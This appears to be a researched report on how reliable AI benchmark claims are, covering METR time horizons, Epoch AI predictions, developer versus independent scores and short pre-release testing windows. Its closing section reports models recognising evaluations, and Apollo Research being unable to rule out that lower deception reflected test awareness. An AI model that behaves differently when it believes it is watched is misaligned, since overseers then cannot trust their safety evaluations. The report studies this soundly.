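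Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC-AGI material. The test puzzles are secret but resemble the public ones, so a model trained on enough similar puzzles can do well even if it is worse at unfamiliar kinds of problems. Chollet and colleagues call this a new form of overfitting, but could not tell whether it was deliberate or how much it raised the scores.

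The colour codes appear in public code and articles about ARC-AGI, so Gemini's use of them is no evidence that it had seen the secret puzzles. The published example also comes from only one model. Giving models the same puzzles in an unfamiliar notation and measuring how far their scores fell would provide a fairer estimate of the effect. ARC Prize instead changed the type of task in ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to explore an interactive environment and discover the goal for itself.

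### METR's results

METR's time horizons arrived in a different order from the models:

| Model | Released | METR's result | Delay | First estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November | 19 November | 13 days | Just under 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 19 December | 25 days | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | 3 February | 77 days | About 4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December | 4 February | 55 days | About 6.6 hours |

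METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release. Gemini 3 Pro came out one day before that model, but at Christmas thezvi was still waiting for Gemini's time horizon.

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *2026-02-05 Daily Ai News* (Dan, 2026) gives an interval of 3 hours 20 minutes to 17 hours 30 minutes for GPT-5.2. Both upper bounds are far above the central estimates.

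### Why the upper bounds were so high

METR gets its intervals by resampling. It randomly draws groups of related tasks from its results, then tasks within those groups, then attempts at each task. The same item can be drawn several times or not at all. METR fits a new curve to each sample, and the spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval.

When METR tested Opus 4.5, only 14 of its 170 tasks took people eight hours or more. Some samples of these tasks would have left out many of the long ones the model had failed, so the fitted horizon could be very long. METR had many more short tasks, so it could set a firmer lower bound. It said it did not think the upper bound reflected Opus 4.5's real ability and would be surprised by a horizon above 20 hours.

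The curve for Opus 4.5 was also unusually flat, because the model did relatively well on long tasks. Its 80% time horizon was only 27 minutes, less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. On a flat curve, a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the horizon. If the model's true chance of success at the estimated horizon h is q instead of 50%, its true horizon is:

h′ = h × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

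The two published horizons for Opus 4.5 imply that β, the steepness of the curve, was about 0.58. If the model's true success rate on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes were 60% rather than 50%, its horizon would double to more than nine and a half hours. For GPT-5, with a β of about 0.83, the same ten-point error would raise the horizon by 63%.

Mistakes on very easy tasks can flatten the curve too. The formula predicts near-certain success on them, so a few failures have a large effect on the fit. METR showed this with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When it replaced that model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones, the curve became steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine. The same change made little difference for other models.

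*How to game the METR plot* objects that METR's original set also had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where most of 2025's frontier progress took place. It argues that so few tasks cannot support strong conclusions about individual models.

### The new task suite and the March correction

METR released a larger set of tasks on 29 January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest.

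METR also moved its tests to Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute. This affected the results less than the new tasks did. On the old tasks, the switch lowered Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon from 289 minutes to 270, well within the confidence interval.

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake that had made its curves too flat. Its program had been choosing the curve that gave the highest value of:

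C × L − β²

Here L measures how well the curve fits the results, and C was 10. The β² term penalises steep curves, so the fitted curve was flatter and matched the results slightly less well. For strong models, this raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon. METR changed C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. According to METR, the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

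Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the corrected figures from METR's data file:

| Stage | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, December | 4.8 hours (1.8–20.4) | – |
| New tasks, January and February | 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) | 6.6 hours (3.3–17.5) |
| After the March correction | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) |

The two revisions almost cancelled out for Opus 4.5, leaving its central estimate close to the one METR published in December, but its upper bound is now about half as high. The intervals for the two models still overlap so much that Opus 4.5 could have the longer horizon.

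The intervals also leave out some sources of error. METR calculates that four out of five researcher estimates of a task's length fall within a factor of four of the true value. When METR tried other reasonable shapes for the curve, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35%. Contamination seems to be a smaller problem, since excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the total, changed most models' horizons by no more than 10%.

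### Results that arrived as successors appeared

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, 56 days after GPT-5.2 and one day after METR's result. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 the same day. Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro by 20 February.

| Model | Days until METR's result | Days until successor | Share of time without a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 56 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 | At most 94 | At least 82% |
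| Opus 4.5 | 25 | 73 | 34% |

METR's result for GPT-5.2 came between 50% and 69% of the way through that model's time as the newest model, if its successor is GPT-5.4 rather than GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex was a specialised programming model, and OpenAI did not release the more general GPT-5.4 until March.

A late result can still help people predict how the next model will perform. METR published estimates for GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 on 20 February, 15 days after their release. akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, lists GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon as 6.5 hours, almost the same as GPT-5.2's, so the older model's horizon would have been a roughly accurate guide to the new one's.

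The same assumption would have been wrong for Anthropic's models. After the March correction, METR put Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, nearly two and a half times the figure for Opus 4.5. By then METR was running out of hard enough tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the new set as "nearly saturated".

### Predicted time horizons

Epoch AI had offered a faster alternative in December. It predicted METR's time horizons from its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Mordi, writing for the news site Aigazine, reported predictions of about 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Opus 4.5.

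Epoch AI made the predictions before METR had published a result for any of the three models. The predictions were public by 14 December, when Dan (2025) wrote in *2025-12-14 Daily Ai News* that Gemini 3 Pro "leads at ~4.9 hours". Dan did not say that the figures were predictions, so readers could have taken them for measurements.

The index rests on a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, developed with researchers from Google DeepMind, which also funded the work. Like CAISI's method for DeepSeek V4, it gives each model a single number for ability, but it rates the difficulty of whole benchmarks instead of single tasks and adds a steepness for each one:

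score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how quickly scores rise with ability. Fitting all the available scores together lets Epoch AI compare models that have not taken the same tests. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

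METR's first estimates put the three models in a different order:

| Model | Epoch AI's prediction | METR's first estimate | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 hours | About 4 hours | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 hours | 6.6 hours | 1.9 |
| Opus 4.5 | 2.6 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro went from first to last. The other two models had time horizons almost twice as long as predicted, although METR's intervals were wide enough to include both predictions.

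Mordi reported that the index matched METR's existing measurements with an R² of 0.92, accounting for 92% of the variation between models. Because the models' horizons ranged from minutes to hours, even a fit this close could leave large errors for individual models. If Epoch AI made the fit in doublings of the horizon, and the models had a standard deviation of two doublings, the errors would have a standard deviation of 2 × √(1 − 0.92), or about 0.57 doublings, which is a factor of about 1.5. A miss by a factor of 1.9 would not be unusual. The index could distinguish a 2023 model from a 2025 one much more reliably than it could rank three models released within a month.

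The models' index scores were also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, that interval alone corresponds to horizons from about 3.5 to nine hours.

GPT-5.2 had been out for at most three days when Epoch AI made its prediction, so it had few benchmark results. The predictions imply that it then scored about two points below Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* now lists the model at 155, two points above Gemini's 153. With these scores, the five-point rule would give GPT-5.2 a horizon about 1.3 times as long as Gemini's, instead of 0.7 times. METR's estimates imply 1.7 times, so the early index scores explain much of why the prediction ranked these two models in the wrong order.

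METR's new tasks complicate the comparison. Epoch AI based its predictions on measurements from the old task set, but METR tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro only on the new one, which had raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. Raising the predictions by the same percentage would give 5.4 hours for GPT-5.2, much closer to METR's 6.6, but 7.6 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, nearly twice what METR measured.

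Neither explanation applies to Opus 4.5, which METR first tested on the old tasks and which still scores slightly below Gemini 3 Pro on the index. Its long horizon probably reflects uneven abilities that a single number cannot capture. Epoch AI lists Opus 4.5 at 14% on chess puzzles and 5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, compared with 48% and 32% for GPT-5.2. On METR's software tasks, the two models' horizons differ by only about an hour.

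## How far the claims stood from independent results, and why

Developers' scores for the 2025 models differed from outsiders' scores by a fraction of a point to more than 20 points. The gaps were smallest on short question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI compared developers' published scores with its own on one such test, GPQA Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice science questions.

### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond

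Epoch AI chose one model from each of eight developers, taking the best performer among those it had tested itself.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
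| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large (2024) | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch AI used another tester's result that Mistral had endorsed.

To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, Epoch AI divided it by the standard error of its own score:

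z = (developer's score − Epoch AI's score) / standard error

Llama 4 Maverick had the largest gap, 2.8 points. Dividing it by its standard error, also 2.8 points, gives a z of 1. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 32% of the time. The threshold was a z of 1.96 in either direction, which chance would exceed only 5% of the time. No other model came closer to that threshold, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

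Seven of the eight models came out in 2025. The developer's score was higher than the independent score for six of those seven, and the average gap across all seven was 1.1 points. The standard errors in the table imply an uncertainty of about one point in that average, so the true gap could be zero. If either score were equally likely to be higher, the developer's would be higher for at least six of seven models about 6% of the time, so the pattern is only weak evidence that developers' scores tend to be higher.

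The entry for Opus 4.1 may make the agreement look better than it was. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1* records that Anthropic's launch table gave the model 80.9%, not the 74.9% used in the entry. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1*, the launch score came from extended thinking, with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. The 74.9% is probably from a run without it. Using 80.9% would give a gap of 7.7 points and a z of 2.4, which would be the only significant result in the table. It would also raise the average gap for the 2025 models to 2.0 points. But the comparison would be fair only if Epoch AI had also let the model think at length.

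### How large a gap 198 questions can reveal

A score on a small test is uncertain even if nobody makes a mistake. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is approximately:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 198 questions, the standard error is about 2.5 points for a model that scores 85% and 3.3 points for one that scores 70%. A gap is significant only if it is at least 1.96 times the standard error, or about 5.0 points (ten questions) for the stronger model and 6.4 points for the weaker one. If a developer had inflated an 85% score by 5 points, Epoch AI's test would have missed it about half the time. Detecting a gap of 1.1 points would take about 4,000 questions.

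However, the test is more conservative than necessary. The formula treats the 198 questions as a random sample from a larger pool, but the developers and Epoch AI asked the same questions. An unusually easy set would raise both scores and leave the gap between them unchanged. Scores would still vary between runs, but testers can reduce that variation by averaging. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this benchmark, according to its description of the method. If developers did the same and published every run, outsiders could detect much smaller gaps.

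Even a larger version of GPQA Diamond would not show how accurate developers' claims are in general. The benchmark needs no tools, scaffold or test machine, which are the things most likely to differ between testers. Epoch AI also included only one model per developer, which left out the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose ten-point gap on this benchmark was more than three standard errors.

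Top scores on GPQA Diamond are also close to the maximum. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists the highest as 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra, so a developer could exaggerate a score at that level by less than four points. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models, according to its *GPQA Diamond*.

### Two broader comparisons

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from a research fellowship programme in AI safety, covers more benchmarks and finds a larger gap. Across 194 pairs of developers' and outsiders' scores, the developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval about 3.5 to 6.6). Donahue's *About This Project* (2026) reports no significant difference between American and Chinese developers.

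If the pairs were independent, the width of that interval implies that individual gaps had a standard deviation of about 11 points. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one score, and subtracting five points from every developer's claim would make many of the claims less accurate.

Some of the paired scores may not be fair matches. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that a language model matched the names of models and benchmarks across three databases, and judged whether two testers had used the same set-up when the records were unclear. Donahue's own audit listed 27 methodological problems, including a tendency to select reasoning versions of models. If the pipeline paired a developer's high-effort score with an outsider's low-effort one, the gap would reflect that mismatch. The project also presents a gap of 0.2 points as typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of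 5.0.

Reuel and colleagues found that such comparisons are rarely possible. Of the nearly 50,000 model-benchmark pairs in their database, 98.2% had results from only one party. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of these (52%) the scores differed by more than 5%. The 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of the disagreements on a test as short as GPQA Diamond could be due to chance.

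Outsiders also lack the information to explain why their scores differ from a developer's. Reuel and colleagues checked which basic settings had been reported for 180 combinations where both the developer and an outsider had published a score. The developers had reported none of these settings, and the outsiders had reported 17% of them on average.

### The largest gaps among the 2025 models

Much larger gaps appeared on tests that involve tools or a lot of computing:

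| Model | Test | Developer's score | Outside score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% | 25.4% | 24 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Humanity's Last Exam | 44.9% | 23.9% | 21 |
| o3-mini | FrontierMath | 32% | 11% | 21 |
| o3 | FrontierMath | 25% | About 10% | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | SWE-bench Verified | 80.0% | 71.8% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 77.2% | 70.6% | 7 |

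In every row, at least one of the testers let the model use tools. Outsiders also check results on this kind of test less often than on some others. In Reuel and colleagues' database, developers were the only source for 15% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

Some errors create a gap between a developer's score and an outsider's, but others, such as contamination, shift both scores in the same direction and leave no gap.

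| Cause | Example | Measured size | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different model version | Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena | 2nd place or 32nd | Raises the developer's score |
| More test-time compute | o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1 | 12 points | Raises the developer's score |
| Best of many variants | 27 equally good variants on LMArena | About 13 rating points | Raises the developer's score |
| Different scaffold | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points | Can change either score |
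| Different problem set | 16 tasks missing from SWE-bench Verified | At most 3.2 points | Can change either score |
| Different programming interface | MiniMax's model on tau-bench | 23 points | Lowers the outside score |
| Faults at the hosting provider | GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond | About 40 points | Lowers the outside score |
| Contamination | Many models on AIME 2024 | 10–20 points | Raises both scores |
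| Errors in the benchmark | Seven models on Humanity's Last Exam | 8–12 points | Lowers both scores |

These sizes come from different tests, and the causes can overlap, so adding them up would not explain any particular gap. But they show that differences in set-up can be as large as the gaps in the previous table.

### Scaffolds, interfaces and problem sets

DeepSeek's R1-0528 illustrates the scaffold's effect well because its weights are public, so every tester could run the same model. DeepSeek reported that it solved 57.6% of SWE-bench Verified with the Agentless scaffold. CAISI measured 44.6%, and *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports 33% with the tools Epoch AI used at the time. Some models in Epoch AI's runs often failed to call the tools correctly, which counted as failing the task. Developers train their models to work with particular scaffolds,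 so a model can do badly in an unfamiliar one without being worse at programming.

Brand and Denain also give examples for closed models. A custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. GPT-4o scored 23% with one open-source scaffold and 33.2% with another. Epoch AI says weaker models depend more on the scaffold, which fits its finding that the choice of scaffold changed Kimi K2 Thinking's score by up to 15 points and GPT-5's by up to 11.

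A tester's program also needs an interface for sending requests to the model. Most companies accept the format that OpenAI introduced for chat, but it may not support all of a model's features. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference between that format and its own interface on tau-bench, where a model serves a simulated customer. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its own newer interface. Both figures are self-reported, but they give outsiders a reason to use the interface the developer recommends.

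Anthropic also changed the tau-bench set-up for Opus 4.1, adding an instruction that encouraged the model to write down its thoughts and raising the step limit from 30 to 100. The higher limit probably mattered little, because most runs finished in fewer than 30 steps and only one took more than 50. For each benchmark, Anthropic reported the higher of the model's scores with and without extended thinking.

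Leaving out a few problems usually matters much less. Epoch AI excludes 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which could change a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved every other task and none of those 16. For GPT-5 mini, the exclusion would have changed the score from 59.9% to 59.8%. The effect can be larger when testers use different editions of a benchmark, as may have happened with o3 on FrontierMath.

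### When the outside score is too low

Outsiders can underestimate a model by a wide margin if the company hosting it makes mistakes. Epoch AI ran the same open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through many hosts. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored around 80% on the best hosts and below 40% on the worst, according to the chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

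Some hosts refused requests, returned empty answers, or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. gpt-oss needed more than 32,000 tokens to answer GPQA Diamond properly, and several hosts did not permit that many. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the answer wrong. It does not do this for the scores it normally publishes, so the 40-point range shows how large a careless tester's error could be rather than the error in Epoch AI's published scores.

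Hosts had more trouble with GLM-4.6 than with the older Qwen3, and Epoch AI says new models' early bugs tend to disappear over time. An outside score is therefore most likely to be too low in the first days after a release, when people most want it. Artificial Analysis's grading error in the first week of Llama 4 also made scores too low.

Testers can also underestimate models for much longer, as Epoch AI did on SWE-bench Verified until it upgraded its set-up in February 2026. A developer's claim that looked inflated next to Epoch's older results may have come from a better set-up.

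A gap alone is therefore not evidence of exaggeration. Rerunning the test with the developer's own set-up is more informative. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, did this on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as the successor to SWE-bench Verified. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports reproducing OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex.

That kind of rerun confirms what a model can do with the best available software. It is less useful for comparing models, because each developer can keep adjusting its scaffold until the score goes up. Epoch AI considers a simple standard scaffold adequate for comparisons and recommends leading products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, for testing what the best models can achieve.

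Reproducing a score also doesn't guarantee that the test worked. IQuest-Coder, a programming model with 40 billion parameters, beat much larger models on SWE-bench, according to The Decoder. A developer known as Xeophon then discovered that the test machines contained each project's later history, including the human programmers' fixes, which the model had read. An outsider who copied the whole set-up would have got the same misleadingly high score.

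Contamination is hard to detect for a similar reason. If a model has memorised public questions, as OpenAI found on SWE-bench Verified, it will do well on them no matter who runs the test. GPQA Diamond's questions are public too, so the close agreement on that benchmark does not rule out contamination.

### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Mistakes in a benchmark can distort scores more than the choice of tester. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes a July 2025 review of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam by the research organisation FutureHouse. FutureHouse found that published research directly conflicted with the answers to about 29% of the text-only questions. Developers kept using the exam, and more than 60% of its appearances in the 2025 launch announcements covered by the paper came after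 the review.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, and several leading AI models attempted each question eight times to help flag suspicious cases. For flawed questions that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and another group of experts made the final decision.

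Only 668 questions passed without changes. Zhai and colleagues corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some corrections affected only the worked solution, which does not count towards a model's score. Questions whose wording or answer changed made up an estimated quarter of the text-only test, based on Gemini 3 Pro's gains of 29.9 points on those questions and 7.8 points on the whole test (7.8 / 29.9 ≈ 0.26).

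| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 11.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 9.1 |

The corrections hardly changed the models' ranking, but they did change the gaps between their scores. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from about seven points to five. The corrections also raised GPT-5.2's score by ten points. OpenAI's original score for the model was only about three points above Artificial Analysis's, so two testers can agree closely on a score that is too low.

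Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Their corrections do not seem to have favoured Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose score rose by slightly less than the nine-point average. The use of AI models in checking is a bigger concern. If the models shared a misconception, their agreement could have persuaded the experts to accept a wrong answer, which would raise every model's score. The experts' final review reduces this risk but does not remove it.

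### Which benchmarks developers announce

An announcement can mislead even if every score in it is accurate, because the developer chooses which scores to include. Suppose two equally good models each have an even chance of leading on any given benchmark. If the developer of one runs 12 benchmarks, its model has an 81% chance of leading on at least five. The developer can then announce five wins and leave out the other results, and outsiders who rerun those five tests will confirm every score.

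Baack and colleagues examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They found 231 different benchmarks across the 112 releases that highlighted at least one. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of just one model. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16%.

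This variety makes it hard to compare models from announcements alone. It does not prove that developers hid bad results, because a model for images needs different tests from one for programming, and new benchmarks replace old ones as models improve. Baack and colleagues had no record of the tests that developers ran but did not announce, so they could not measure how much the selection favoured each model. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 gives one indication of this effect, since most of the disagreement over how far the model lagged came from tests DeepSeek had not reported.

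Developers also described the same tests differently. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning or the ability to work as an agent. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "cost-efficient intelligence". A reader who relied on these labels could take one programming score as evidence of several abilities.

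None of the 231 benchmarks tested for bias, harmful behaviour or resistance to attacks. Developers may still have run such tests, because they usually report them in model cards, which Baack and colleagues left out. But people who read only an announcement would learn nothing about a model's safety from its benchmark scores.

Developers had helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they tested their own models, and more than half of these came out in 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten that it had made. A company may know best which tasks its customers care about, and outsiders can use its test if it publishes the questions and the grading method. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, for example, and competitors adopted it widely. But a company that creates its own test also decides what counts as success, and it can design the test around work its models already do well.

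## How long independent testing took, and what held it up

Outside results for the 2025 models appeared from release day to more than eight months later. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) puts the usual lag at "weeks to months" but gives no data. The dates in the earlier cases and METR's measurement log allow a rough count. The wait depended mostly on the kind of test and on whether the tester could use the model before its public release.

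### Delays by model and type of test

The table counts days from public availability. METR's results are for long tasks, mostly in software. The last column gives an example of another outside result for the same model.

| Model | METR had early access | Days to METR's result | Days to another outside result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 44 | 9 (ARC-AGI-1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 39 | – |
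| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 0 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | No result | At most 7 (LMArena) |
| o3 | Yes | 0 | 2 (FrontierMath) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Not known | Undated | 72 (SWE-bench Verified) |
| Grok 4 | Not known | 11 | 0 (ARC-AGI-2) |
| gpt-oss | Not known | 1 or 2 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not known | 1 or 2 | – |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | No result | 40 (CAISI's tests) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not known | 1 | 0 (SWE-bench Verified) |
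| Kimi K2 Thinking | Not known | 13 | 1 (Artificial Analysis) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not known | 77 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Yes | 0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not known | 25 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | Not known | 55 | 0 (ARC-AGI-2) |

For the five models that METR tested with early access, the median delay between release and METR's published result was zero days, with a range of 0 to 39. The exception, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shows that early access does not guarantee an early result. METR did most of the work on it in a single week but published 39 days after the release.

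For the other nine models with a dated METR result, the median time from release to result was 13 days, and the range was 1 to 77. But three of these results came within two days of release. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks, so it had probably started testing those models before release as well. Without those three results, the median rises to about 35 days.

Results on other tests came sooner. ARC Prize had scores ready on release day for the two models it tested early, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2. The other seven results in the last column took a median of seven days, with a range of 0 to 72. The 72 days for Opus 4 is an upper limit, because another tester may have published a SWE-bench score sooner.

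These medians come from a small, non-random sample. METR favours models whose results will help assess autonomy risks, tests some others out of curiosity, and warns readers not to treat its list as complete. Adding or removing two or three models can change a median by weeks, as the fast results show.

The dates are also imperfect. METR's log went online in February 2026, so METR must have filled in the 2025 entries retrospectively. The GPT-5 entry is dated 6 August, a day before OpenAI released the model and METR published its report. The same entry covers gpt-oss and Opus 4.1, so their delays could be either one or two days. METR may also have announced some results before or after adding them to the log.

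### Releases that METR did not cover

Six of the year's 22 main releases appear in neither the log nor METR's list of evaluation reports: Grok 3, Llama 4, Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. METR may still have measured them, since the log also omits Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have published time horizons. If it did not, limited capacity or low priority is a more likely reason than lack of permission, because five of the six are open-weight and METR could test them without the developer's approval.

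Other outsiders tested most of the six in some way, but some of the year's claims went unchecked, such as Grok 4 Heavy's AIME score and Meta's results for Llama 4 Behemoth.

The gaps continued in 2026. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 on its page as recent models without a time horizon. It took at least 54 days to publish a time horizon for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### How long testers had before release

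Early access often lasted only about a week. The table mixes two measures, because some sources give the time from first access to release and others give the time spent testing.

| Model | Released | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days of access |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week of work |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
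| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Four weeks from first access |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AI Security Institute | 7 days from first access |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 15 days from first access |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days of testing |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | A one-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days of testing |
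| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | A one-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days from first access |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days of testing |

Most of these figures come from miclchen, who compiled them with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked them. The list covers only cases where someone disclosed the length of access, so these cases may not be typical.

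Anthropic's system cards confirm the figures for the AI Security Institute. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* dates the institute's access to 22 September, a week before the release. The Opus 4.5 *System Card* (2025) records eight days of testing from 13 November. The Opus 4.6 *System Card* (2026) gives three working days, and the dates on which Apollo Research received the model.

Sources sometimes give different lengths for outside testing of OpenAI's models. For o3, the system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks. For GPT-5, METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before release, but the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) puts the longest continuous access for any outsider at two to three weeks. Both figures could be right if METR's access was interrupted or ended before the release.

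Outside testers had seven days between first access to Sonnet 4.5 and its release, including the time they needed to write up their results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate the model. In the table, only GPT-5's four-week testing period reaches the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations.

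OpenAI had started earlier with some older models. According to miclchen, it began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before the launch, and outside testers had versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months.

### What testers could do in a few days

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with up to three weeks can find obvious problems using existing benchmarks and basic prompting, but usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed runs. The main danger is a false negative, in which evaluators miss a model's dangerous ability.

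In three days with Opus 4.6, the AI Security Institute looked for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none. In 2.3% of interactions, the model mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, up from 72%. The institute warned that a model able to recognise tests might behave differently in real use, and said it had tested for only a few kinds of sabotage.

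Fuller results can take months. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's sabotage tests of Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5. It came out in April 2026, more than four months after the release of Opus 4.5 and nearly eight months after that of GPT-5.

Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January, before the model's release on 5 February. Apollo found no severe misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model's responses often included statements that it was being tested. Apollo decided that it could learn little without substantial new experiments, which would take a long time. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and said its testing should not count as evidence "for or against the alignment" of the model.

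Apollo had already encountered this problem with Sonnet 4.5, but still published preliminary findings for that model. Sonnet 4.5 clearly referred to being tested in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. It was less deceptive than earlier models, but Apollo could not rule out that this was because it recognised the tests.

More time would have helped Apollo, but Charnock and colleagues note that longer access can delay a release and requires more supervision from the developer's staff. The model can also change during testing, so the results may apply to a version that the public never gets.

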